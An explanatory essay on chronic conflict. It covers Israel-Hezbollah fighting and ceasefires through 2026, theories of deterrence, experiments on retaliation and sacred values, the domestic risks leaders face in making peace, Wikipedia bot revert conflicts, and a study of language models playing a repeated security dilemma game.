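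This method had worked in 2015, but Israel no longer accepted the previous limits, under which about 60,000 of its citizens could not go home. In mid-September 2024 the Israeli cabinet made their return a war aim. Over two days, Israel then detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios. Israeli air strikes killed more than 500 people on 23 September, and Israel killed Nasrallah on 27 September. Its troops entered Lebanon a few days later.

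*Rules of the Game in Asymmetric Conflicts* (Sobelman, 2025) argues that a weaker actor can impose such limits on a stronger one if it can protect its own forces and keep its opponent vulnerable. By September 2024 Israel knew where many of Hezbollah's commanders and launchers were, and Hezbollah did not know how much Israel knew. Israeli planners had expected thousands of missiles a day in a full-scale war, but Hezbollah never managed anything close to that. Hezbollah's earlier restraint may have helped convince Israel that escalation was safe.

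### A ceasefire that restrained one side

The war ended with a ceasefire on 27 November 2024. About 4,000 people had died in Lebanon since October 2023, and about 130 on the Israeli side. The ceasefire required Hezbollah to leave the area south of the Litani river, Israel to withdraw within 60 days, and the Lebanese army to take over.

Israel kept five hilltop positions and continued to bomb what it described as Hezbollah's attempts to rearm. Lebanon and Hezbollah called these strikes violations. The strikes killed more than 300 people in the first year, according to Lebanon's Health Ministry. Hezbollah rarely fired back, even after Israel killed its new military chief in Beirut in November 2025. This is roughly what Sobelman's theory implies, since Hezbollah could no longer protect its forces or threaten Israeli cities as it once had.

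The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and by 2 March the war had spread to Lebanon. As in October 2023, the limits on violence broke down after a crisis that began elsewhere. President Donald Trump announced a ten-day ceasefire in Lebanon on 16 April, according to Thinking Palestine's *Deterrence, Doctrine*, but the fighting soon became deadly again.

### The ceasefires of June 2026

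In early June, Israel and Lebanon agreed to renew the ceasefire if Hezbollah, which was not a party to the agreement, stopped attacking, according to CBS News' *Israel and Lebanon agree to renew ceasefire if Hezbollah cuts off attacks* (2026). Naharnet's *Israeli strikes on south and east kill at least 3, despite 'truce'* (2026) reports that within hours, Israeli strikes killed at least three people in eastern Lebanon and Hezbollah claimed several attacks on Israeli troops in the south.

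On the night of 18 June, Hezbollah killed four Israeli soldiers. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly promised to exact "a very heavy price", and Israeli aircraft and artillery struck across southern Lebanon. Washington privately told Iran that Israel would not escalate further and that it was up to Hezbollah to stop. American and Qatari negotiators, with help from Iran, arranged another ceasefire that afternoon. *Israel, Hezbollah agree to new ceasefire, US official says* (Ben Kimon, 2026) gives this account, based partly on a CNN report. Netanyahu could sound uncompromising to Israelis because Iran, Hezbollah's patron, had already received a milder message.

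A week later, Israel and Lebanon signed a framework agreement in Washington. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it set out a process for disarming Hezbollah and would let Israel return to its borders once the threat to its citizens was gone. The agreement also created a group of American, Israeli and Lebanese officers to coordinate the process (Martinez and Psaledakis, 2026, *Israel-Lebanon framework agreement sets process to disarm Hezbollah, Rubio says*).

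Each side soon accused the other of exploiting or breaking the truce. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire*, reports that Israeli officials said Hezbollah was regrouping and gathering intelligence on Israeli troops. Israeli forces had killed more than ten Hezbollah members in a day, though they were under orders to stay on the defensive. Hezbollah accused Israel of repeatedly violating the ceasefire and reserved the right to respond, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Hezbollah reaffirms right to defend Lebanon amid continuous Israeli violations of truce* (2026).

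The violence then declined unevenly. In early September, Israeli attacks killed at least 19 people in 24 hours, bringing the Health Ministry's toll since 2 March to 4,381 (Berjawi and Abushamala, *19 killed, 24 injured in Israeli attacks on Lebanon*, 2026). Lebanon's state news agency reported that eleven died in one village, two of them infants (CNA, *Lebanon says Israel conducts wave of deadly strikes*, 2026). Over the next two months the toll rose by only nine.

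### Mowing the grass

The Israeli scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir gave the best-known defence of periodic force in a 2014 article. They argued that groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah have aims that rule out a settlement and so much local support that Israel cannot destroy them. They concluded that Israel should strike from time to time to reduce the groups' weapons and leadership, and accept a few years of quiet as success. Israeli officers call this "mowing the grass". The phrase is callous, given how many civilians die in these operations, but it conveys that nobody expects the result to be permanent.

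Invented numbers can illustrate what such a strategy can achieve. Suppose a group acquires 1,000 rockets a year and its opponent destroys half the stock every two years. The stock will eventually rise to 4,000 before each operation and fall to 2,000 after it, never reaching zero. If the group's patron doubles the supply, both figures double. If the operations stop for 17 years, the group gains 17,000 rockets at the original rate.

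The last case resembles Lebanon after the 2006 war. Hezbollah had perhaps 15,000 rockets before the war, and common estimates for 2023 were around 150,000. Israel attacked the supply lines in Syria, but the threat of retaliation kept it from attacking the stockpile in Lebanon. Those years are weak evidence against periodic strikes, because Israel mostly refrained from them. They do show that waiting may let an opponent become too dangerous to strike.

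The period after November 2024 is a better test. Israel struck Hezbollah almost constantly for 15 months, and Hezbollah still fought another war. It might have fought harder without the strikes, but they could not remove the reasons for the conflict. Crisis Group's *From Gaza to peace with Palestinians, Israel has no long-term strategy* (2021) described the same problem in Gaza, where the Israeli government spoke of achieving deterrence while the underlying disputes remained and the death toll grew.

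### Cumulative deterrence

Unlike mowing the grass, which reduces an opponent's capabilities, cumulative deterrence is meant to change what the opponent wants. Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, wrote in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* (2004) that no single victory deters an enemy for good, but a long series of them may gradually persuade it to give up its larger aims.

The main evidence comes from Israel's neighbours Egypt and Jordan, which fought Israel repeatedly before signing peace treaties. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Little Bit Pregnant* acknowledges that each of these wars was in one sense a failure of deterrence, but argues that Israel's repeated victories had a long-term effect. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, makes the more modest claim that cumulative deterrence is a way to manage a conflict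 and may help create the conditions for a political solution.

Egypt is an awkward example, however, because it made peace only after its army had done unexpectedly well in 1973, and it got the Sinai peninsula in return. Israel has no comparable territory to offer Hezbollah. The theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can treat each new war as another defeat for the enemy to learn from.

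Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, argues that a state with good defences can fall into an "attrition trap" because it can live with repeated small attacks. The weaker side then only has to keep going, and treats its survival as a victory. During the 2006 war, Nasrallah similarly defined victory as not being defeated militarily. Lieberman regards long periods of attrition as a sign that deterrence has already failed, and includes Hezbollah until 2006 among the failures.

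The October 2023 attack discredited both ideas for many Israelis. Israel had fought Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021, and before the attack Israeli officials believed Hamas was deterred. *"Hamas is deterred" as wishful thinking* (2025) blames this belief for dangerous complacency among political and military leaders. *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack* (Lupovici, 2024) asks why Israel kept trusting deterrence despite several signs that it had limited effect on Hamas.

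Critics draw very different conclusions from this. *The Failure of Deterrence*, from the left-leaning Israeli think tank Molad, says governments relied on painful blows because they had given up on political agreements. Others in Israel concluded that the country should no longer allow a strong enemy on its border, whatever that enemy seemed to intend. *Deterrence is not dead*, from JISS, a conservative institute in Jerusalem, defends the concept but argues for modifying it.

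Hezbollah's conduct in October 2023 is consistent with partial deterrence. Nasrallah joined the conflict, but he did not send his fighters into northern Israel when the Israeli army was least prepared. The threat of Israeli retaliation may well have been one reason.

### Has Hezbollah come closer to elimination?

In *Israel's Victory in Lebanon* (December 2024), Carter judged that Israel had defeated and severely weakened Hezbollah, but expected the group to begin rebuilding. Hezbollah has since lost more fighters, commanders and ground. Yet in June 2026 it killed four Israeli soldiers in one night, and the United States needed Iran's help to arrange a ceasefire with it. Hezbollah is far weaker than it was in 2023, but it is still organized and able to continue the conflict.

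The Tamil Tigers lost because the Sri Lankan army could occupy all their territory and no outside power would stop it. Israel would have to occupy much of Lebanon to do the same to Hezbollah, and the United States has been pressing Israel to hold back. Hezbollah also has electoral support, which air strikes on its commanders do not remove. Calculli (2025), who asks how Hezbollah has withstood attempts to destroy it, notes that it came to lead a strong coalition in parliament.

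Hezbollah's military recovery depends heavily on Iran. The group lost its main overland supply route when Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, and Iran has its own war to recover from. If money and weapons stop arriving, continued Israeli strikes could destroy Hezbollah's weapons faster than it can replace them. The group would then be unable to fight a major war, though it could probably still carry out raids and ambushes.

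The Lebanese state could do more than Israel to end Hezbollah as an armed organization, but disarmament poses a commitment problem for both Israel and Hezbollah. Henkin recounts that in 1997 Nasrallah said the state would be responsible for security in the south once Israel left. Israel left in 2000, but Hezbollah cited the Shebaa Farms as a reason to keep its weapons, so Israelis have grounds to doubt that another withdrawal would lead to disarmament. Hezbollah can point to Israel's strikes after the 2024 ceasefire as evidence that holding its fire did not bring safety. The Israeli presence in southern Lebanon also restores the argument for armed resistance that Hezbollah partly lost when Israel withdrew.

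Under the current plan, Israeli troops leave one area at a time, and the Lebanese army moves in and confiscates Hezbollah's weapons there. This is meant to avoid the question of whether Israel's withdrawal or Hezbollah's disarmament should come first. The first handover took place on 21 July 2026 in the town of Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, according to Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). On 30 November, Israeli aircraft struck neighbouring Zawtar al-Sharqiyah and another southern town, and drones flew over Beirut, according to Lebanese media cited in Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026).

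## Experiments and surveys on retaliation, distrust and compromise

Experimenters can simulate a conflict on a very small scale, with students and modest sums of money, and rerun it with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real conflict such as the one between Israel and Hezbollah. Surveys can show how people who live in a long conflict react to a particular offer or attack.

### When a longer future makes people fight

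People tend to cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later. Pedro Dal Bó found this in a 2005 experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Commitment models imply that expecting a long future makes cooperation less likely when power is about to shift, because the declining side then has more to lose by waiting.

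*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) reports a bargaining experiment with 72 students. In each round, player A offered player B a share of one dollar. If B refused, both paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 per cent after that. The chance of another round was 30 per cent for half the students and 70 per cent for the other half.

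With the longer future, fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to B. Accepting the entire first dollar and then facing a stronger opponent is worth only about $1.56, so A cannot offer enough to prevent a fight. With the shorter future, B should accept any offer above about 73 cents.

Once the students had some practice, they refused 61 per cent of first-round offers of at least 70 cents when the future was long, and 35 per cent when it was short. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the theory implies figures close to 100 and zero. Across offers of all sizes, the gap was only 12 percentage points, and it appeared only in the second half of the sessions. The result may therefore apply less well to governments, which rarely get to practise a crisis dozens of times.

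In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) studied a different reason to fight. Pairs of students competed for 100 points a round, and each student had to spend 30 on "arms". If both chose to split the prize, each kept 20 points a round. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked the winner. The winner then received all 100 points in every later round and no longer needed arms, while the loser got nothing more.

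| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The 72 students fought far more often when the game was likely to continue. Because either player could start a fight, even a minority of aggressive choices caused fights in about half the pairs when the game would not continue.

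The experiment supports Powell's point that the expense of deterring an opponent can make war attractive, but only where victory removes the opponent. If the loser returned at full strength in the next round, fighting would bring an average of 5 points a round and splitting would bring 20, however long the game lasted. The result is therefore a poor guide to the conflict between India and Pakistan, though a better one to the American decision to invade Iraq.

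Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, found that repeated interaction considerably reduced players' efforts to take from each other. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of conflict at the start. To stop, players had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources. The prospect of a long future seems to encourage peace if the loser will still be there to retaliate, but war if defeat removes the loser.

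### How long feuds last and what stops them

Many experiments on retaliation use a public-goods game. Players decide how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each player does better by paying nothing. Players can then spend money to fine each other, and this often raises contributions. Rival governments can nearly always retaliate, but the review *Punishment* points out that most of the studies in which fines raised contributions prevent the target from doing so.

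Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, gave 96 students in groups of four five chances to fine each other after each decision about the fund. They counted a vendetta when one player fined another, was fined in return and then fined the other player again. Each group had about one vendetta per period of the game on average. Vendettas lasted 3.9 rounds, but 46 per cent stopped only because the rounds ran out, so many would presumably have gone on longer. Students who took part in a vendetta finished with €10.44 on average, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

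The reason for the first fine strongly affected whether a vendetta followed. When someone who had paid into the fund fined someone who had not, a vendetta followed in 23 per cent of cases. After other first fines, which the target could more easily regard as unfair, the figure was about 50 per cent. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, in *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, similarly found that a fine was much more likely to start a feud when the players could reasonably disagree about what was fair. Most rivals can reasonably disagree in this way. India and Pakistan, for example, each have a serious argument for their claim to Kashmir, so each is likely to see the other's "punishment" as aggression.

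Some of the students learned to wait until the last round to fine others, when nobody could retaliate. In each of the later periods, ten of the 96 spent heavily on fines in that round, and many of these fines were revenge for earlier ones. A lack of retaliation therefore does not necessarily mean that an opponent has forgiven earlier attacks.

When Fehl and colleagues had another 42 students play in pairs, there were only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings. But a fine in the paired game cost at least five times as much as the smallest fine in the group game, and about 80 per cent of the players cooperated, which left less to punish, so the result doesn't show that two rivals feud less than four. Pairs did much worse in *Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014), where two players competed for a prize that each had some chance of winning. Retaliation led to the worst possible outcome in two-thirds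 of cases, even when aggression brought no immediate gain. In the working paper, Bolle and colleagues reported that this happened whether or not the players' initial chances were equal.

Fear of retaliation can also prevent feuds. In *Pointless vendettas* (2009), two groups of four could pay to destroy each other's earnings over ten rounds, and fear of retaliation kept the rate of destruction down to 13 per cent. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), players could continue retaliating from one period to the next. They avoided feuds by punishing much less, but cooperation and earnings then fell. South Korea faced a similar choice between punishing an attack and avoiding a feud after North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong in 2010.

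A longer game does not necessarily solve this problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, had ten groups of four play each version of the game for 30 periods. In the second half, groups that could not punish earned an average of 22.7 points per player per period. Groups that could punish anonymously, without retaliation, earned 27.7. Groups that could retaliate almost without limit earned 24.3, not significantly more than groups without punishment. Two of these ten groups accounted for most of the excess punishment, because their members kept feuding while the others mostly did not. An average can therefore hide a few very destructive relationships, as it does in the data on wars between states.

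Retaliation seems to depend on emotion as well as calculation. Hopfensitz and Reuben found that anger drives repeated retaliation, while guilt restrains it. A player who feels guilty is more likely to accept a fine, which may be why justified punishment started fewer vendettas.

Retaliation is harder to measure in a real conflict than in an experiment. David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman studied daily deaths during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. In 2008 they reported that Israel responded predictably to deadly Palestinian attacks, but that Palestinian groups showed no such pattern. In 2010, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues also counted rocket fire, even when it killed nobody, and concluded that both sides retaliated. Counting only deaths may miss much of the retaliation by the side with weaker weapons.

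### Would governments behave like students?

The students in these experiments earned roughly as much as they would have in a few hours of casual work, and higher stakes can change behaviour. In a 2011 experiment in poor villages in north-east India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues let people reject an unfair division of money if they gave up their own share. Rejections almost disappeared when the sum reached many months' wages. If anger works the same way in politics, laboratory games exaggerate how much governments will sacrifice for revenge. But the games may also understate it, because a student who loses a few euros is not grieving for anyone, and other people bear much of the burden of a government's revenge.

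Professional experience may matter less than expected. Alex Mintz and colleagues found in 2006 that military officers and students looked for different information before deciding what to do about a conflict. But Joshua Kertzer later pooled 162 comparisons between political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually responded to experiments in similar ways. Tingley also sees no clear reason why students should react to a longer future in the opposite way from leaders. This gives some confidence that the effects would run in the same direction among leaders, but hardly any that the percentages would be the same.

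### Shared beliefs that sustain a conflict

Israelis and Palestinians learn about each other from childhood, unlike players in a laboratory, who usually meet as strangers. The Israeli psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal argues that societies in a long, violent conflict develop an "ethos of conflict", a set of shared beliefs that helps them endure it. He lists eight themes. People believe that their goals are just, their security is in danger, their own group is good, it is the victim, and the opponent is illegitimate. They also value patriotism and unity, and see themselves as wanting peace.

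Such beliefs are useful during a war, since they explain people's suffering and give them a reason to sacrifice. According to Bar-Tal, they later become an obstacle, because people use them to interpret new information. Someone who is sure that the enemy never wants peace will see a conciliatory offer as a trick. This resembles the misreading of friendly acts in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, except that here the errors all go in one direction and people teach the beliefs behind them to their children.

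Bar-Tal examined 124 Israeli schoolbooks approved for use in 1994, during the Oslo peace process. Security was the most prominent theme, followed by a positive image of Jews and their role as victims, while peace appeared infrequently. In a 2011 survey of Israeli Jews, Eran Halperin and Bar-Tal found that people who held conflict-supporting beliefs were less open to new information about the conflict and less willing to compromise.

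A survey like this cannot show whether the beliefs or the conflict came first. Beliefs about danger may block compromise, but repeated attacks also give people good reason to feel in danger. Bar-Tal's account is probably best at explaining why attitudes persist after circumstances have improved, but even then attitudes can change quickly. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt visited Jerusalem in November 1977, four years after Egypt had attacked Israel. Ten months later, Israel's parliament voted 84 to 19 for the Camp David accords, which required returning all of Sinai to Egypt.

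### Compromise over sacred values

Fearon proposed solving the problem of indivisible prizes with some other kind of compensation. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested what happens when people regard such compensation as immoral. They call something a sacred value if a person refuses to trade it for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), they surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students.

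Each person considered one version of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza in return for peace. A second version added American aid of $1 billion a year for a hundred years. In a third, the Palestinians would also give up a claim sacred to many of them, that refugees have a right to return to what is now Israel.

Nearly half of the settlers regarded the land as sacred. For them, the money made the deal more offensive and increased support for violent opposition, while the Palestinian concession reduced that support. The Palestinian groups reacted similarly to deals that involved their own sacred values. Money made deals more acceptable to people who thought the issue was important but not sacred. A mediator who offers aid could therefore win over moderates while further angering the people most likely to resist.

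Atran and colleagues also asked Israeli and Palestinian leaders about such trade-offs. Several rejected money but showed some interest in an apology or recognition. This makes the finding more relevant to policy, but leaders know that negotiators on the other side may read their answers. A politician who calls a piece of land sacred may be sincere or may be holding out for better terms, which is again the problem of private information.

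Ordinary people may also overstate how absolute their values are. In 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people who said they would never trade a value changed their minds after thinking of possible exceptions. The Israeli evacuation of Gaza offers a rough test of this, because fighting one's own army is much harder than refusing a deal in a survey. In August 2005, soldiers and police removed about 8,000 settlers in just over a week. Many settlers resisted and some had refused compensation, but hardly any used serious violence against the troops.

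### Attempts to soften attitudes

Some psychologists have tried to change the beliefs that Bar-Tal describes. In 2011, Halperin, Carol Dweck and colleagues had Israelis and Palestinians read an article claiming that violent groups can change. They did not mention the other side in the article, but its readers viewed the other side more favourably and were more willing to compromise than people who read that groups don't change. Each experiment had only about 50 to 80 participants. Amit Goldenberg and colleagues, including Halperin and Dweck, tested the idea again in 2018 with 508 Israelis who attended five-hour workshops. Those who attended a workshop on group change were more hopeful and more willing to make concessions than those who attended one on coping with stress, and the difference lasted through six months of frequent violence.

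A stranger method is to show people exaggerated versions of their own views. In 2014, Boaz Hameiri and colleagues showed Israelis short films suggesting that Israel needed the conflict, for instance to have heroes. Viewers became more willing to compromise, and the effect was still present a year later. A larger campaign in one Israeli town softened the attitudes of its more hawkish residents. These follow-up studies are encouraging, but Halperin took part in all of them, and replications by unconnected teams would be more convincing.

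A 2021 review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 64th percentile of tolerance. Larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that the average overstates the true effect. Most experiments used brief treatments and measured the results soon afterwards.

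Few of these studies measure behaviour, but Salma Mousa's did. After the defeat of the Islamic State in northern Iraq, she assigned Christian footballers either to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event. Trusting the Muslims they met through football did little to change how the players behaved elsewhere.

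Events can change attitudes more than any workshop. Gallup found that Israeli support for an independent Palestinian state alongside Israel fell from 61 per cent in 2012 to about 25 per cent in late 2023, after the Hamas attack, though much of the decline came before the attack. Support among Palestinians fell by a similar amount over the same period.

### What leaders risk by making peace

Even a public that wants peace may punish a leader whose offer fails. Using data from 1950 to 1990, Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, found strong evidence that leaders who cooperated with a rival and got nothing in return were more likely to lose power than those who took a harder line. This gives leaders a reason to continue a rivalry they would prefer to end. Each leader can also see that the other faces the same risk, which makes a generous reply less likely.

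The comparison has at least two weaknesses. Leaders may make risky offers because they are already in trouble, as follows from Clary's argument about economic crises, and might have lost office without making them. The data also leave out leaders who made no offer because they expected punishment, so the figures could understate the deterrent.

Israel's 1996 election shows how little violence it can take to weaken a leader who favors compromise. Shimon Peres, one of the architects of the Oslo accords, was well ahead in the polls until Hamas bombings killed about 60 people in February and March. He lost to Benjamin Netanyahu by about one percentage point. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor later estimated that an attack within three months of an Israeli election raised the right's share of the local vote by 1.35 percentage points. Hamas, which opposed the accords, was able to weaken Peres even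 though he had negotiated with a different party.

But people who vote for the right do not always oppose concessions. In a 2010 study, Eric Gould and Klor found that attacks had made Israelis more willing to give up territory, even as they moved toward right-wing parties, which had themselves become more accommodating. Beyond a certain level of violence, further attacks reduced that willingness.

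Leaders usually gain little popularity from using force, although people often claim that they keep an enemy for this reason. Bradley Lian and John Oneal looked at 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the average change in the president's approval was zero. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 50 per cent to about 90 after September 2001, but that followed an attack on the United States. Argentina's military rulers won cheering crowds when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but their leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the defeat.

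An existing rival may make this temptation stronger, because the public already believes in the threat. Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins found in 2004 that economic trouble was linked to more military disputes mainly when a state had an enduring rival. This gives the claim some support, but inflation may also have made those states look weak and invited challenges. Overall, the evidence that leaders lose by offering peace too early is stronger than the evidence that they gain by starting a fight.

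Hawks are less vulnerable to the charge of weakness. *To Agree or Not to Agree* notes that scholars have emphasized hawks' advantages in making peace. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found support for this in survey experiments with Americans. Voters had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawkish president pursued it, even if the policy failed. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister who returned Sinai to Egypt, was a hawk. But most hawks don't want to make conciliatory offers, and the doves who do want to make them face a greater political risk.

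Most of this research is about elected leaders, but most rivalries include at least one leader who does not face a real election. Such a leader still depends on supporters, some of whom may gain from the rivalry while others lose. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that changes in this coalition fundamentally influence when rivalries end. General Pervez Musharraf, who had led Pakistan's army in the 1999 war with India and then seized power, could negotiate over Kashmir without much fear of the generals. His envoys and India's made considerable progress in secret talks from 2004. But in 2007 Musharraf dismissed the chief justice, which set off mass protests, and he resigned the next year without an agreement.

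## Observed conflicts between automated agents

Bots, programs that edit Wikipedia automatically, undid each other's work most often on articles such as those about Pervez Musharraf, Uzbekistan, the Arabic language and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Simple bots feel no anger and have no voters or generals to satisfy, so any lasting conflict between them must have other causes.

### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied all edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They computed a hash, a short code that depends on the full text, for each version of an article. A later version with the same hash as an earlier one meant that someone had restored the old text and undone the edits in between, which Wikipedia calls a revert. The researchers treated whoever made the first undone edit as the target of the revert.

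"Even Good Bots Fight", a study of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, identified 1,549 bots, each with a human owner. Over those ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans' edits 3 times. Bots reverted other bots an average of 24 times in the German edition and 185 times in the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years, typically with about a month between reverts. In the English edition, 46 per cent of the bot pairs with any reverts had reverted each other, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs.

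Over ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans an average of 3 times. This gap is weak evidence that bots are more prone to conflict, because they make far more edits than people do. Reverts of other bots made up only 0.2 per cent of bots' edits, compared with about 8 per cent for humans. "Even Good Bots Fight" (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) still concluded that well-meant bots could end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that these conflicts had ended since 2013, when Wikipedia began moving the links to a central database called Wikidata.

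### Mostly maintenance

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis for seven language editions up to 2016. They found 561,936 reverts between bots on articles. In 93.9 per cent of these, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. Half of the reverts came more than two months after the original edit. Using the notes that bots leave with their edits, and checking samples by hand, they classified 95.8 per cent of the reverts as maintenance of language links or redirects (pages that forward readers from one title to another).

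One supposed fight was between Xqbot and DarknessBot. In 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations". An older page still forwarded readers to the previous title, so Xqbot updated it. Months later another editor took the spaces out, and DarknessBot updated the page again. This counted as a revert because it restored the earlier text exactly, but the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the human editors.

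This kind of upkeep probably also explains why so many pairs of bots had reverted each other even though nearly all individual reverts went unanswered. Tsvetkova and colleagues tracked each pair's reverts across all articles. Two bots that maintain thousands of links will eventually undo each other's work in different places, and these unconnected corrections can look like a years-long feud.

Two agents that repeatedly undo each other's changes are not necessarily hostile. Researchers who count militarized disputes have a similar problem when they judge whether a series of clashes belongs to one quarrel. Their problem is milder because a militarized dispute involves the threat or use of force, whereas a revert may be part of a shared task. To tell whether reverts are hostile, a researcher needs to know what each side was trying to do.

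### The conflicts that remained

Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5 per cent, or some 3,000. The lower figure includes only repeated reverts by the same pair of bots on the same page, each within 180 days of the edit it undid. It may be slightly too low, because the fights they identified on English Wikipedia alone come to about 0.6 per cent of the total. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they may have been inclined to see its bots favourably, but they published their data and code for others to check.

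The longest conflict the study describes was between two Wikipedia bots, Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote some links in an unnecessarily long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot then restored the long form. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts. The bots' owners had no real disagreement, and Mathbot's owner fixed the problem once someone pointed it out.

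A much faster conflict began in July 2016, when a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II's owner switched it off, corrected the code and restarted it.

People found it harder to stop a conflict between bots when they disagreed with each other. Mathbot's owner wanted its lists to include links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept changing those links. Dozens of editors argued about this for two months and wrote 17,500 words. They eventually agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

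None of these bots could eliminate another, and their fights did so little harm that people could overlook them for a long time. In that respect they resemble the rivalries Cox describes in which the harm is also small. But any Wikipedia administrator can block a malfunctioning bot, and states have no comparable authority above them. Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedia's editors had already identified and resolved every bot conflict the two researchers came across.

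### Language models in a security dilemma

Wikipedia's early bots followed fixed rules, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can compare options and explain a choice, so researchers have begun to use them as players in games about war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models in a repeated security dilemma, where each side may attack because it fears the other will.

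In each period, each player chose to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while being attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but in the baseline version the players did not know this. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each model in each of four versions. The table gives the share that ended in war; the figures for individual models are derived from the totals and differences he reports.

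| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

More games ended in war with three players partly because there was one more player who might attack. If each player had kept the same independent chance of attacking as in the baseline, about 71 per cent of the games would have ended in war. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline but sometimes did with three players.

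Every game with a known end led to war. In the tenth and last period there is no future to protect, so attacking is the better choice. A player who expects an attack in the tenth period has little reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This argument appeared in several models' written reasoning. McBride and Skaperdas found that students fought more when the game was likely to continue, but in their experiment the winner kept collecting the prize, whereas in Chupilkin's game an attack ended the future for both sides.

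Communication reduced the number of wars, even though promises were not binding. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. In 27 of the 34 wars that still occurred with communication, only one side attacked.

The experiment measures how readily language models start a war. It cannot show whether they would stay in a chronic conflict, because any attack ends the game, leaving no chance to retaliate, limit the fighting or make peace. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 started in the first period, before the players had any experience of each other.

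The exact percentages may also depend on how Chupilkin described the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should test several versions of a prompt before drawing conclusions. Chupilkin replies that there is no natural set of all possible prompts to sample from. That is true, but testing a few alternative wordings would still have been informative.

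### Wargames that continue after an attack

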